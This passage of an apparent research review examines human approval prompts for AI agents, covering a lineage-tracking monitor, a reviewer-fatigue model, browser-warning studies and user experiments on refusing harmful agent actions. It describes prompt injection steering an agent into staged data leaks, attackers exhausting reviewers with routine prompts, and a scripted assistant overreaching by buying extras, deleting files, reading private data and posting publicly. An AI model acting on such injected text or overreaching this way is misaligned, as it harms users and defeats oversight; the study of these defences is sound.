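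In this example, a user who opened report.csv would probably notice the problem, because rows of invoices look nothing like a few totals, and a client that displayed the whole attachment would make the violation close to a local one. But suppose an injected instruction gets the agent to share a folder with an outsider on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent asks to copy the payroll file into it. Tuesday's prompt can show the tool, the entire file and the folder's name without showing that the outsider has access. Unless somebody stopped the sharing on Monday, the file leaks, because even an attentive user has no reason to refuse the copy.

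To catch such cases, the client needs a record of where data came from and who can reach it. Hossain and colleagues designed a monitor that logs each tool call with its actual effects and never relies on the agent's account of what it did. From the log it builds a graph of which files derive from which, and who has access to them. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies a lineage rule:

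L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the ancestry of z, the set of everything z came from. The rule requires the new file's ancestry to include the ancestry of every input. The agent read the raw invoice rows before writing report.csv, so the rows are in the ancestry of report.csv, whatever the file's name.

The rule tends to list too many ancestors, so a row listed as an ancestor may not be in the new file. A legitimate file of totals also has the raw rows among its ancestors, because the agent had to add them up, so ancestry alone cannot distinguish the permitted file from the forbidden one. The monitor therefore also has to take into account how the agent produced the file when it checks a restriction such as "summary totals only".

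Before a consequential action a, the monitor uses the recorded state S to project the action's effect, written Φ(S, a), and compares it with the user's policy P. The result is one of three verdicts, which it tests for in this order:

| Verdict V(P, S, a) | When it applies |
|---|---|
| U, unknown | The lineage record is incomplete for this action |
| B, violation | The record is complete, and Φ(S, a) violates P |
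| A, allowed | Neither of the above |

A monitor with only two verdicts would have to treat missing evidence either as permission, which lets leaks through, or as proof of a violation, which it isn't. In the strict configuration that Hossain and colleagues evaluated, the system blocks actions with verdict U as well as B. They present the definitions as the intended behaviour and do not guarantee it for unfamiliar tools, side effects the monitor cannot observe, or ambiguous policies. The exception for ambiguous policies matters a good deal, because people rarely state their restrictions as clearly as "summary totals only".

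The confirmation prompt can use the same record. Hossain and colleagues propose, and have tested on volunteers, a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and then states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. In the invoice example, the dialog would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Whether the user can see the leak then depends on what the client has recorded during the task, and changing the layout of an ordinary prompt could not supply that information.

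### When asking more often is less safe

Coverage is the easiest of the three factors for a client maker to raise, because it only takes more prompts. Raising it stops more leaks only if the refusal rate doesn't fall too far. In the invented example, raising coverage from 0.5 to 1 helps as long as users still refuse more than 15% of the harmful requests they could recognise. If the extra prompts lower that rate from 30% to 10%, they stop 5% of leaks, down from 7.5%.

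Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off. The model uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, which the author labelled by hand and of which 83 were dangerous. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, asks a human reviewer about those that reach a threshold, and lets the others run. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity C. After that, reliability r falls by two percentage points with each further prompt until it reaches a floor of 20%. If ℓ is the number of prompts so far,

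r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous requests at the 35th prompt and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through because the guard doesn't prompt for them, or because it prompts so often that the reviewer stops checking. Turan varied the guard's threshold for prompting to find the setting that let the fewest through in total.

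| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about everything is the less safe policy, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Turan obtained this result from a model, without studying any people, and states that it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. With a reviewer who never tired, asking about everything would always be safest.

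Other assumptions also limit how well the numbers apply to everyday use. Two thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous, whereas nearly all everyday actions are harmless. The reviewer makes no mistakes at first and never gets a break. The conclusion also depends on the model's assumption that actions run if nobody is asked about them. If the guard blocked them instead, asking less often would prevent some of the user's work but would not let any more dangerous actions through.

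In the same model, an attacker can exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. If the guard requests approval for 88% of routine actions, 50 of them produce about 44 prompts, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 approves the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the guard requests approval for only 26%, the reviewer begins to fail after the attacker has added roughly 100 routine actions.

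Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 existing applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairings, the tool would run by default with no enforced approval. If every application asked before using any tool that the tool's maker had not labelled safe, the figure would drop to 5.4%. But users would also see a prompt in 82.6% of pairings with tools that had looked risky and turned out not to be destructive, up from 32.5%. How much of the added protection would remain depends on how quickly people tire of the extra prompts, which Yao and colleagues did not measure. Turan proposes fitting the fatigue curve to real reviewers as the next step.

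## Experiments on earlier security warnings and permission dialogs

Researchers have measured how people respond to earlier security dialogs in browsers, on phones and on websites. Many arguments about approval fatigue in AI agents rely on these studies, whose results vary widely. More than nine in ten users heeded the most effective browser warning, but only three in ten heeded another, and most phone users ignored Android's permission lists.

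### Browser warnings in the field

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to full-page warnings in Firefox and Chrome. They used statistics that both browsers collect from users who agree to share them, covering 25.4 million warnings between late April and early July 2013.

A malware warning means a site may install harmful software, and a phishing warning means it may be posing as another site to steal passwords. Both depend on a Google list of dangerous sites that is almost always right. An SSL warning means the browser cannot confirm it has reached the site the user asked for. An eavesdropper may be intercepting the connection, but a site owner's mistake in setting up the server triggers the same warning.

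| Warning | Users who clicked through, Firefox | Users who clicked through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the first two rows correspond to refusal rates of 77% to 93%. The SSL row can't be converted this way, because a user who continues to a familiar site with an expired certificate may have made no mistake. The Firefox SSL figure is also the least reliable of the six, because it comes from 10,976 warnings seen by people testing pre-release versions, while the Chrome SSL figure comes from 16.7 million.

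Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Bypassing the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain the gap. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's, yet users bypassed it more often.

Part of the gap comes from what the two browsers counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's exception for a site, while Chrome asked on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record two warnings and a clickthrough rate of 50%, and Chrome ten warnings and a rate of 90%, for the same behaviour. Approval rates for agents have the same problem, because an "always allow" button removes the calls users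 most readily approve from later counts. Two clients can therefore report very different rates for equally careful users.

Many people decided quickly. Among those who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Still, some users were thinking about the choice. In 21.3% of cases where Firefox users opened the dialog for adding an exception, they unticked the box that would have made it permanent.

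Where the browser named the certificate error also seems to have mattered. Chrome named it in the main text, and clickthrough ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an untrusted issuer. Firefox named it only in the second dialog, where users confirmed at least 80% of the time for each of the common errors. Most users who reached that dialog had probably already decided to proceed, which may explain some of the difference. Few users looked for further explanation. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details".

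### Where "more than 90%" comes from

Wang and colleagues compare approval fatigue in coding agents to browser security, and write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. In the field data, neither browser's clickthrough rate for SSL warnings came near 90%, and even the type of error that Chrome users bypassed most often stayed below 82%. For their figure, Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 interview study of analysts who handle alarms in security operations centres, not of browser users responding to SSL warnings.

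Akhawe and Felt review laboratory experiments, some of which found clickthrough rates of 90% or more. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues showed SSL warnings to 100 participants as they looked up information online. On a bank's website, 90% clicked through the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, but only 55% did in Firefox 3, which had a new warning. On a library website, the rates were 95%, 100% and 60%, respectively. The warning's design therefore made a large difference even in the laboratory.

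People also seem to be less careful in laboratory studies. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the study or wanted to finish the task. In an online banking study from 2007, 53% of the 57 participants ignored the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Experiments on agents have the same problem when volunteers are protecting data that isn't theirs.

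The mistaken figure does little to weaken Wang and colleagues' wider argument that better design can make people heed a prompt they would otherwise ignore. They give SSL warnings as an example, and it is a good one. Google redesigned Chrome's warning so that its visual cues steered users towards the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, though more than a third still went ahead.

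### Permission lists and consent dialogs

In 2011, an Android phone listed the permissions an app wanted on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users through advertisements in apps, then interviewed 25 others in the San Francisco Bay Area while they installed apps on their own phones. The researchers did not reveal their interest in security until late in the interview.

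In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in the interviews, four looked, ten didn't look but knew the list existed, and ten had never noticed it. Three of the ten who knew about it volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped.

Reading Android's permission list would not have helped most participants much. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. Interviewees who explained the permissions of an app they already used got 39% right on average. Nine of 25 correctly answered whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. The headings also misled people. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money",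 and almost as many respondents thought it allowed an app to charge their credit card as thought it allowed calls.

More than half of survey respondents (56.7%) claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues put little weight on this because the question followed a quiz about permissions, and only five of the 25 people interviewed could describe a case. Two of those five understood the permissions very poorly. Two of the 25 had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them. The sample is very small, but it illustrates how a safeguard that requires people to notice, then understand, then act can lose people at each step.

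Consent dialogs can also train people to agree. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. A smaller share of users agreed when the wording was polite or the buttons made the decision look voluntary, although social psychology would predict the reverse. Users were more likely to accept blindly the more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement. The researchers argue that licence agreements had already accustomed users to dialogs that leave no real choice. They infer this from the pattern of answers and from response times, and did not measure anyone's earlier exposure.

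Newer field data comes from cookie banners. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, a study still labeled preliminary, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the banners they saw in ordinary browsing. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. Of the manipulative designs, hiding the other options behind an extra click had the strongest effect.

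That result seems to conflict with the browser study, where extra clicks hardly seemed to deter anyone. The likely reason is that people facing a security warning want to reach the page and will click until they do, while few people care enough about cookies to search for a way to refuse them. Users of agents also want to continue their work, so they will probably approve more calls, including harmful ones, if a client makes "deny" harder to find than "allow".

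### How repetition dulls attention

Habituation is a declining response to something a person encounters repeatedly. A brain-imaging experiment, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures. A weaker brain response doesn't prove a worse decision, since people may recognise a familiar warning with less effort and still obey it.

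In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments on ways to draw attention to the key information in a dialog. Some designs changed only the dialog's appearance, while others briefly withheld the risky option. After answering dialogs in rapid succession, only 14% of participants immediately recognised that the message had changed. A follow-up comparing four levels of exposure found that showing a dialog more often cut the proportion who spotted a change to a third.

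In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) object that experiments like these show participants an unrealistic number of warnings in one short session, so they ran two longer ones. In the first, they scanned participants' brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered between days but still declined over the week.

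In the second experiment, people installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks and saw warnings about the apps' permissions. Participants came to heed the warnings substantially less. One group saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, for example with a symbol, a red background or a small movement on the screen. This group's caution fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. This is the strongest evidence here on habituation because it records decisions over weeks and compares two designs.

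It is also relevant to Turan's simulated reviewer, who tires over time and never gets a break to recover. Field evidence supports the decline, but assuming no recovery is too pessimistic for anyone who stops work at night, though it may be about right for a single long session.

### What carries over to agents

Agent prompts most resemble the Android permission list and the cookie banner. Felt and colleagues note that users saw permission warnings for about 90% of apps, so the warnings did little to distinguish bad apps from good ones. Prompts that appear before every email or shell command have the same problem. Browser malware warnings appear only when there is already good evidence that a site is dangerous, so their low clickthrough rates are a poor guide to how many harmful calls people will refuse when every call produces the same dialog.

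The older experiments showed people many warnings in one session, which is an artificial pace. This is less of a problem when applying their results to agents, because a coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times in one task.

Almost nobody opened the linked explanations in the browser warnings, so people probably won't expand a collapsed list of tool arguments in a confirmation prompt dozens of times a day.

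Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed security warnings, which matters for coding agents because many of their users are software developers. People running Chrome's nightly test builds clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the ordinary version. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings and Windows users 8.9%, although Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may feel more confident or find warnings patronising, but they had no direct measure of skill.

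Users' responses to prompts are harder to predict when an agent is acting for them. Someone who sees a browser warning chose the site and knows why they wanted to visit it, whereas a user supervising an agent asked for a result and the agent chose the steps. That user might refuse an odd step more readily because they have no attachment to it, or might approve it because they assume the agent has a reason. The older studies can't show which tendency is stronger because their participants were acting for themselves.

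Each request from an agent is new, but this may not keep people alert as the changing warnings did for Vance and colleagues. Those warnings changed in ways that were hard to miss, while an agent's client puts new arguments into the same box every time. That is much closer to the experiment in which only 14% of people noticed at once that the message had changed. Because the requests are new, people also can't rely on past experience as they sometimes reasonably could with browser warnings. Someone who has seen the same certificate error on the same site for a year has some basis for ignoring it, but an email to a new recipient needs a fresh judgement.

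The largest difference between browser warnings and tool-approval prompts is the evidence behind them. Agent approval inherits the old problems of consent dialogs, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* notes, but the supplier invoices also could not be judged from the request alone. Google's list had already identified the dangerous site, so browser users only had to believe the warning. Chrome's redesign could steer people towards the safe answer because there was one to recommend. A client that asks about every outgoing email usually can't determine whether "allow" or "deny" is right, and highlighting the wrong answer would make matters worse. When a client has specific grounds for suspicion, as ChatGPT does after a Safe Url alert, it can word the prompt as a warning, and the browser studies are then a much better guide to what users will do.

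## Experiments in which the prompt stated the harmful action

Two experiments in the summer of 2026 measured how often people refuse an agent's harmful request when the confirmation prompt states the harmful action. Because the text on the screen was enough to reveal the harm, the results are close to a pure refusal rate. In one experiment, people refused 13.6% of the harmful requests. In the other, people who had to approve or reject every action themselves refused about 60%.

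### One dangerous command in a coding session

Before Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one confirmation prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

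The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
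| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A sample of this size fixes the testers' rate to within about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. They refused 5% of the commands it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as harmful. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

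Testers' refusal rate for the dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so these figures compare people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, some of the fall could come from people who click quickly and so get through more prompts. A real decline is still likely, given how people responded to repeated warnings in earlier research.

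The testers' early refusal rate may matter more than its later decline, because they let most harmful commands through even before fatigue set in. Early in a session, they refused about one harmful command in six, which is less often than Turan's simulated reviewer at its most tired (20%). A client that asked rarely enough to keep every user that attentive could expect about the same refusal rate.

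Anthropic's announcement did not list the commands, so it is unclear how many would have sent data out and how many would have deleted something. It also did not report how often the same testers refused harmless prompts, so some of the 143 refusals could have been ordinary refusals that happened to fall on the swapped prompt. Anthropic published the comparison to justify a change to its own product. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through.

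### An assistant that did more than the user asked

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US residents who do not work in software. They took about 11 minutes on average and received $10. They imagined a near future in which a general assistant handled their email, calendar, travel and banking, and they supervised it through one scripted day with 18 actions.

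Eleven of the actions were needed for the user's request, such as booking a ride to the airport or messaging a roommate. The other seven were overreach. The assistant called the airport to confirm a flight, added $12 of travel insurance, bought a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleted an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and posted publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants saw the technical name of the tool only if they opened a "more info" box.

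Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, an automated reviewer let some actions run and sent the doubtful ones to the participant. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, made these decisions before the study, so everyone in the group saw the same prompts. It sent participants ten actions, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, participants decided in advance whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these kinds and ran automatically.

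| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with doubtful cases sent to the user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including rule setup |

People who were asked to approve each action allowed 94.1% of the required actions and wrongly denied about 6%. These wrong denials are a modest drawback in a session where seven of 18 requests are overreach, but a much larger one in everyday use, where nearly every request is harmless.

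Rules set in advance gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for the action and the order of events, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The weakness came mostly from participants choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants received ordinary prompts for 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. These were about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

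Participants with rules also allowed more of the overreach they saw, 66.8% compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. The two figures are not fully comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" for private data did not see prompts about it, so the first figure leaves out the most cautious decisions. But this can't explain the weaker overall protection, because the 39.6% in the table includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

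Yan could not establish why people with rules approved more. Choosing "ask" may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants' answers to questions about similar actions before the task were a poor guide to what they did. In 56 cases, participants saw a prompt for a kind of request to which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24 of those cases. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs.

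Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. The result was similar among the 94 people assigned at random, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action. That estimate is rough because only 16 of them had set rules.

The automated review design shows that much of the protection from a model's correct suspicion can be lost when users make the final decision. The model had doubts about all seven overreach actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. Blocking the ten doubtful actions would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 required actions: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the airport ride, and deleting a duplicate itinerary. With users deciding, 96.9% of the required actions ran. The model might have judged some actions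 differently if it had known that its doubts would block them.

### Bank records, private messages and a public post

Three of the seven overreach actions are close to a data leak. The table shows how many of the people who saw each prompt allowed the action.

| Action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
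| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

The public post is the only one of the three that sends information out, and people refused it most often. The other two only read data, but refusing them also protects the user, because an agent can't leak records it hasn't read, even through a later call that runs without a confirmation prompt.

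When participants were asked to approve every action, they refused these three requests 70% of the time, compared with 59.6% for all seven. The average for all seven is lower mainly because 30 of 34 people allowed the call to the airport. With groups this small, one person changes a figure in the first column by about three percentage points.

Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", the strongest option, as their rule for private data, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". A "never" rule would have blocked both the bank and the message requests without interfering with any required action, since none touched private data. Counting the automatic permissions, 17 of the 35 let the assistant read the bank records and 19 let it read the messages. As Yan notes, participants had to set a general rule without knowing what it would later cover, so choosing "ask" was not unreasonable.

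### Why one group refused so much more often

People stopped a $25 lounge pass far more often than a clearly dangerous command, even though the command was worse. The two studies also differed in how they worded the request, how rare the harmful requests were, what participants thought their job was and what they stood to lose. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in a single experiment, so the evidence can show the direction of each factor's effect but not how much of the gap it explains.

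Yan's participants read sentences such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while the coding testers saw commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 31 involve approval prompts that gave the user too little information. Some commands were too long to follow, and others were short but unclear. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Anthropic calls its commands clearly dangerous, so they were presumably easier to judge than "python3 setup.py". Even so, a tester glancing through dozens of similar lines could miss a command that is clear to a researcher who studies it, which may explain part of the low refusal rate.

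Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. The swapped command was unexpected by design and, because it was clearly dangerous, probably often involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges too. Yet 86.4% of the testers let it through. Other answers in the survey fit this result better. Just under half of respondents said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default.

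Plain wording would be hard to reproduce in a real client, because Yan wrote the descriptions by hand and a client connected to many servers would need software to translate each tool's technical details. Yan built such software, using a language model that reads a tool's name, description and schema and decides which kinds of action it can perform. In a simulation where the user had set a "never" rule for each kind of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered that to 11%, but raised the share of tools stopped or queried unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model, which a hostile tool maker would supply.

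The harmful requests were also far rarer in the coding study. For a tester who had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one, the rate was below 2%. In Yan's study, 39% of the prompts were overreach when people approved every action, and 70% were overreach with automated review. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) demonstrated this in *Hacking The Human*, using simulated office work in which participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each group's emails and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%.

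The frequency of overreach doesn't fully explain the refusal rates, though. Most of the prompts shown to the group with automated review were overreach, yet that group refused slightly less often than the group that had to approve every action. Participants in the automated review group had read that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, and some may have assumed that anything truly bad would not reach them. The prevalence effect may also matter mostly when problems are rare and people have little reason to expect one.

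The instructions told Yan's participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the coding testers were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. Knowing the purpose of a test improves performance. In *The design of phishing studies* (2015), half of the 117 participants knew that the researchers were testing their ability to identify phishing emails, and they were significantly better than the others at telling phishing from genuine email. The paper warns that studies of informed participants may not represent real users, who get no reminder of the danger as they read their mail.

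Participants in Yan's study had an even stronger hint. Five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described an assistant doing something the user had not asked for: buying an optional extra, posting a public update, deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts, and reading private messages. These match six of the seven overreach actions they later saw. The seventh, a call to the airport, was the only one nearly everyone allowed, but that may be because it was cheap and possibly helpful rather than because no question had described it. Either way, the 59.6% comes from people who had just thought about whether they wanted an assistant to do these things, which users of a real product seldom do before a prompt appears.

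Taking more time probably helped as well. People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each decision, while many Chrome users clicked through a certificate warning in a second and a half. In another experiment on phishing, *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, participants had no time limit, knew the aim and saw as many attacks as genuine emails. The researchers list all three among the reasons their results may not apply to ordinary inboxes.

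Both studies paid their participants, but they differed in the situation participants were asked to take seriously. The testers worked in an environment that held nothing of theirs, where a sensible person might approve a strange command because it could harm no one. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Yan's scenario was also fictional, but participants were asked to imagine their own bank account and messages. Refusing also caused them no trouble, because the scripted day went on, whereas a tester who refuses a command may have to sort out what the agent does next before the coding task can continue.

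The test environment may have made the testers less careful, but it would not have affected the automated reviewer in the same way. The gap between the testers' 13.6% and the reviewer's 89% therefore probably overstates the reviewer's advantage over a developer working on a live system, though we can't tell from the experiment by how much. To match the reviewer, that developer would have to refuse more than six times as often as the testers did.

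Other evidence suggests that the low rate among coders is not just a product of the laboratory. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers apparently see the code as the work they need to check and the prompt as a step toward getting it.

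Wu and colleagues found that developers were most likely to approve an action without a close look when it involved access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36%), and least likely when it involved reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%). This is worrying for data exfiltration because developers check least carefully at the point where an agent could send data away. The developers estimated their own habits, so the true figures may well be higher.

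### No attacker and no real data

No one could have lost data in either experiment. The dangerous command in the coding study was only text, and Yan's bank account and messages were made up. Real stakes might make people more careful, as using their own passwords did in the online banking study. The experiments also didn't reproduce the deadlines and long days of real work.

These experiments also had no attacker. Yan's assistant overreached on its own, usually for a plausible reason such as helping with a travel budget, and none of the seven actions sent private data to the wrong person. In the coding study, the experimenters supplied a command unrelated to what the agent had been doing, so a tester who was following the work could have noticed the mismatch. An agent acting on an attacker's planted instruction could instead propose a command that fits its earlier steps and explain why it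 is needed.

An attacker can also choose conditions that make refusal less likely. A patient attacker can wait until the user has answered many harmless prompts, when testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, and can choose a technical action over one that reads like a plain sentence. An attacker would avoid the conditions that helped Yan's participants, who saw frequent overreach and had been warned what it would look like. For an unannounced attack in a coding session, 13.6% is therefore the better starting estimate, while 60% is closer to what an attentive person can do with a well-written prompt. Both figures apply only when the prompt names the harm, and an attacker who can influence the wording of a call has little reason to let that happen.

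## Experiments in which the cause or context was hidden from the user

In the user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people approved 55% of an agent's unsafe requests when the confirmation prompt gave only a short description of its next step. People who also saw the user's instructions and a record of what the agent had already done approved between 24% and 33%. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless because the violation lay in earlier steps, as with the supplier invoices. The study is therefore closer than the coding and overreach experiments to what a user faces when hostile text has steered the agent.

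### Four versions of one approval request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and a different group of 20 used each of four interfaces. After two practice requests, each volunteer approved or denied 12 more, of which six were legitimate and six broke the user's instructions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

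The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second also showed the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth was the researchers' proposed prompt. It contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of approving, which was stated in a sentence directly above the buttons. That sentence did not call the result a violation, so volunteers still had to compare it with the restriction.

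| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
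| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Volunteers with the full log approved 27 fewer unsafe requests than those with the conventional prompt, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. The paper gives no confidence interval for this drop. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a range of about 10 to 35 points. The true interval is somewhat wider because each person made six of these decisions, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the drop.

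Part of the gain may be because the first two interfaces did not show the user's restriction, so volunteers had to judge a request without seeing the rule it might break. A real user would have typed that rule and might remember it, at least in a short task. A conventional prompt could therefore do somewhat better in everyday use than it did here.

Even the conventional prompt helped volunteers tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. They denied 45% of the unsafe requests (54 of 120) and only 8% of the legitimate ones. The call itself could reveal a violation of the rules in only 40 of the unsafe requests, so volunteers must have denied at least 14 of the other 80, either because something in the description seemed odd or because they were guessing.

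The evidence for the fourth interface is weaker. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the comparison for subject area, workflow length and the order of the requests, and allowed for differences between people and between scenarios. Unsafe approvals were then 7.9 points lower with the arranged version than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Given the data and the model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that interval. The arrangement might prevent one unsafe approval in every five unsafe requests, or none. Its effect on legitimate requests is just as unclear. Approvals of those were 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher.

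The arranged version did not help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either version. In 12-step workflows, they approved fewer unsafe requests with the arranged version (13 of 60) than with the log (20 of 60), but these groups of requests are small and overlap. Volunteers also approved violations that were evident from the call itself, 7 of 40 with the arranged version and 10 of 40 with the log, although both versions showed the restriction.

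Several conditions of the study made careful answers more likely. Half of the requests were violations, and the volunteers knew their job was to review an agent's actions. The sentence above the buttons was always correct, whereas a real client's monitor would sometimes write an incorrect one. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study of whether people notice incorrect sentences. They did not preregister their analysis, which they describe as exploratory.

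### Working with a compromised assistant

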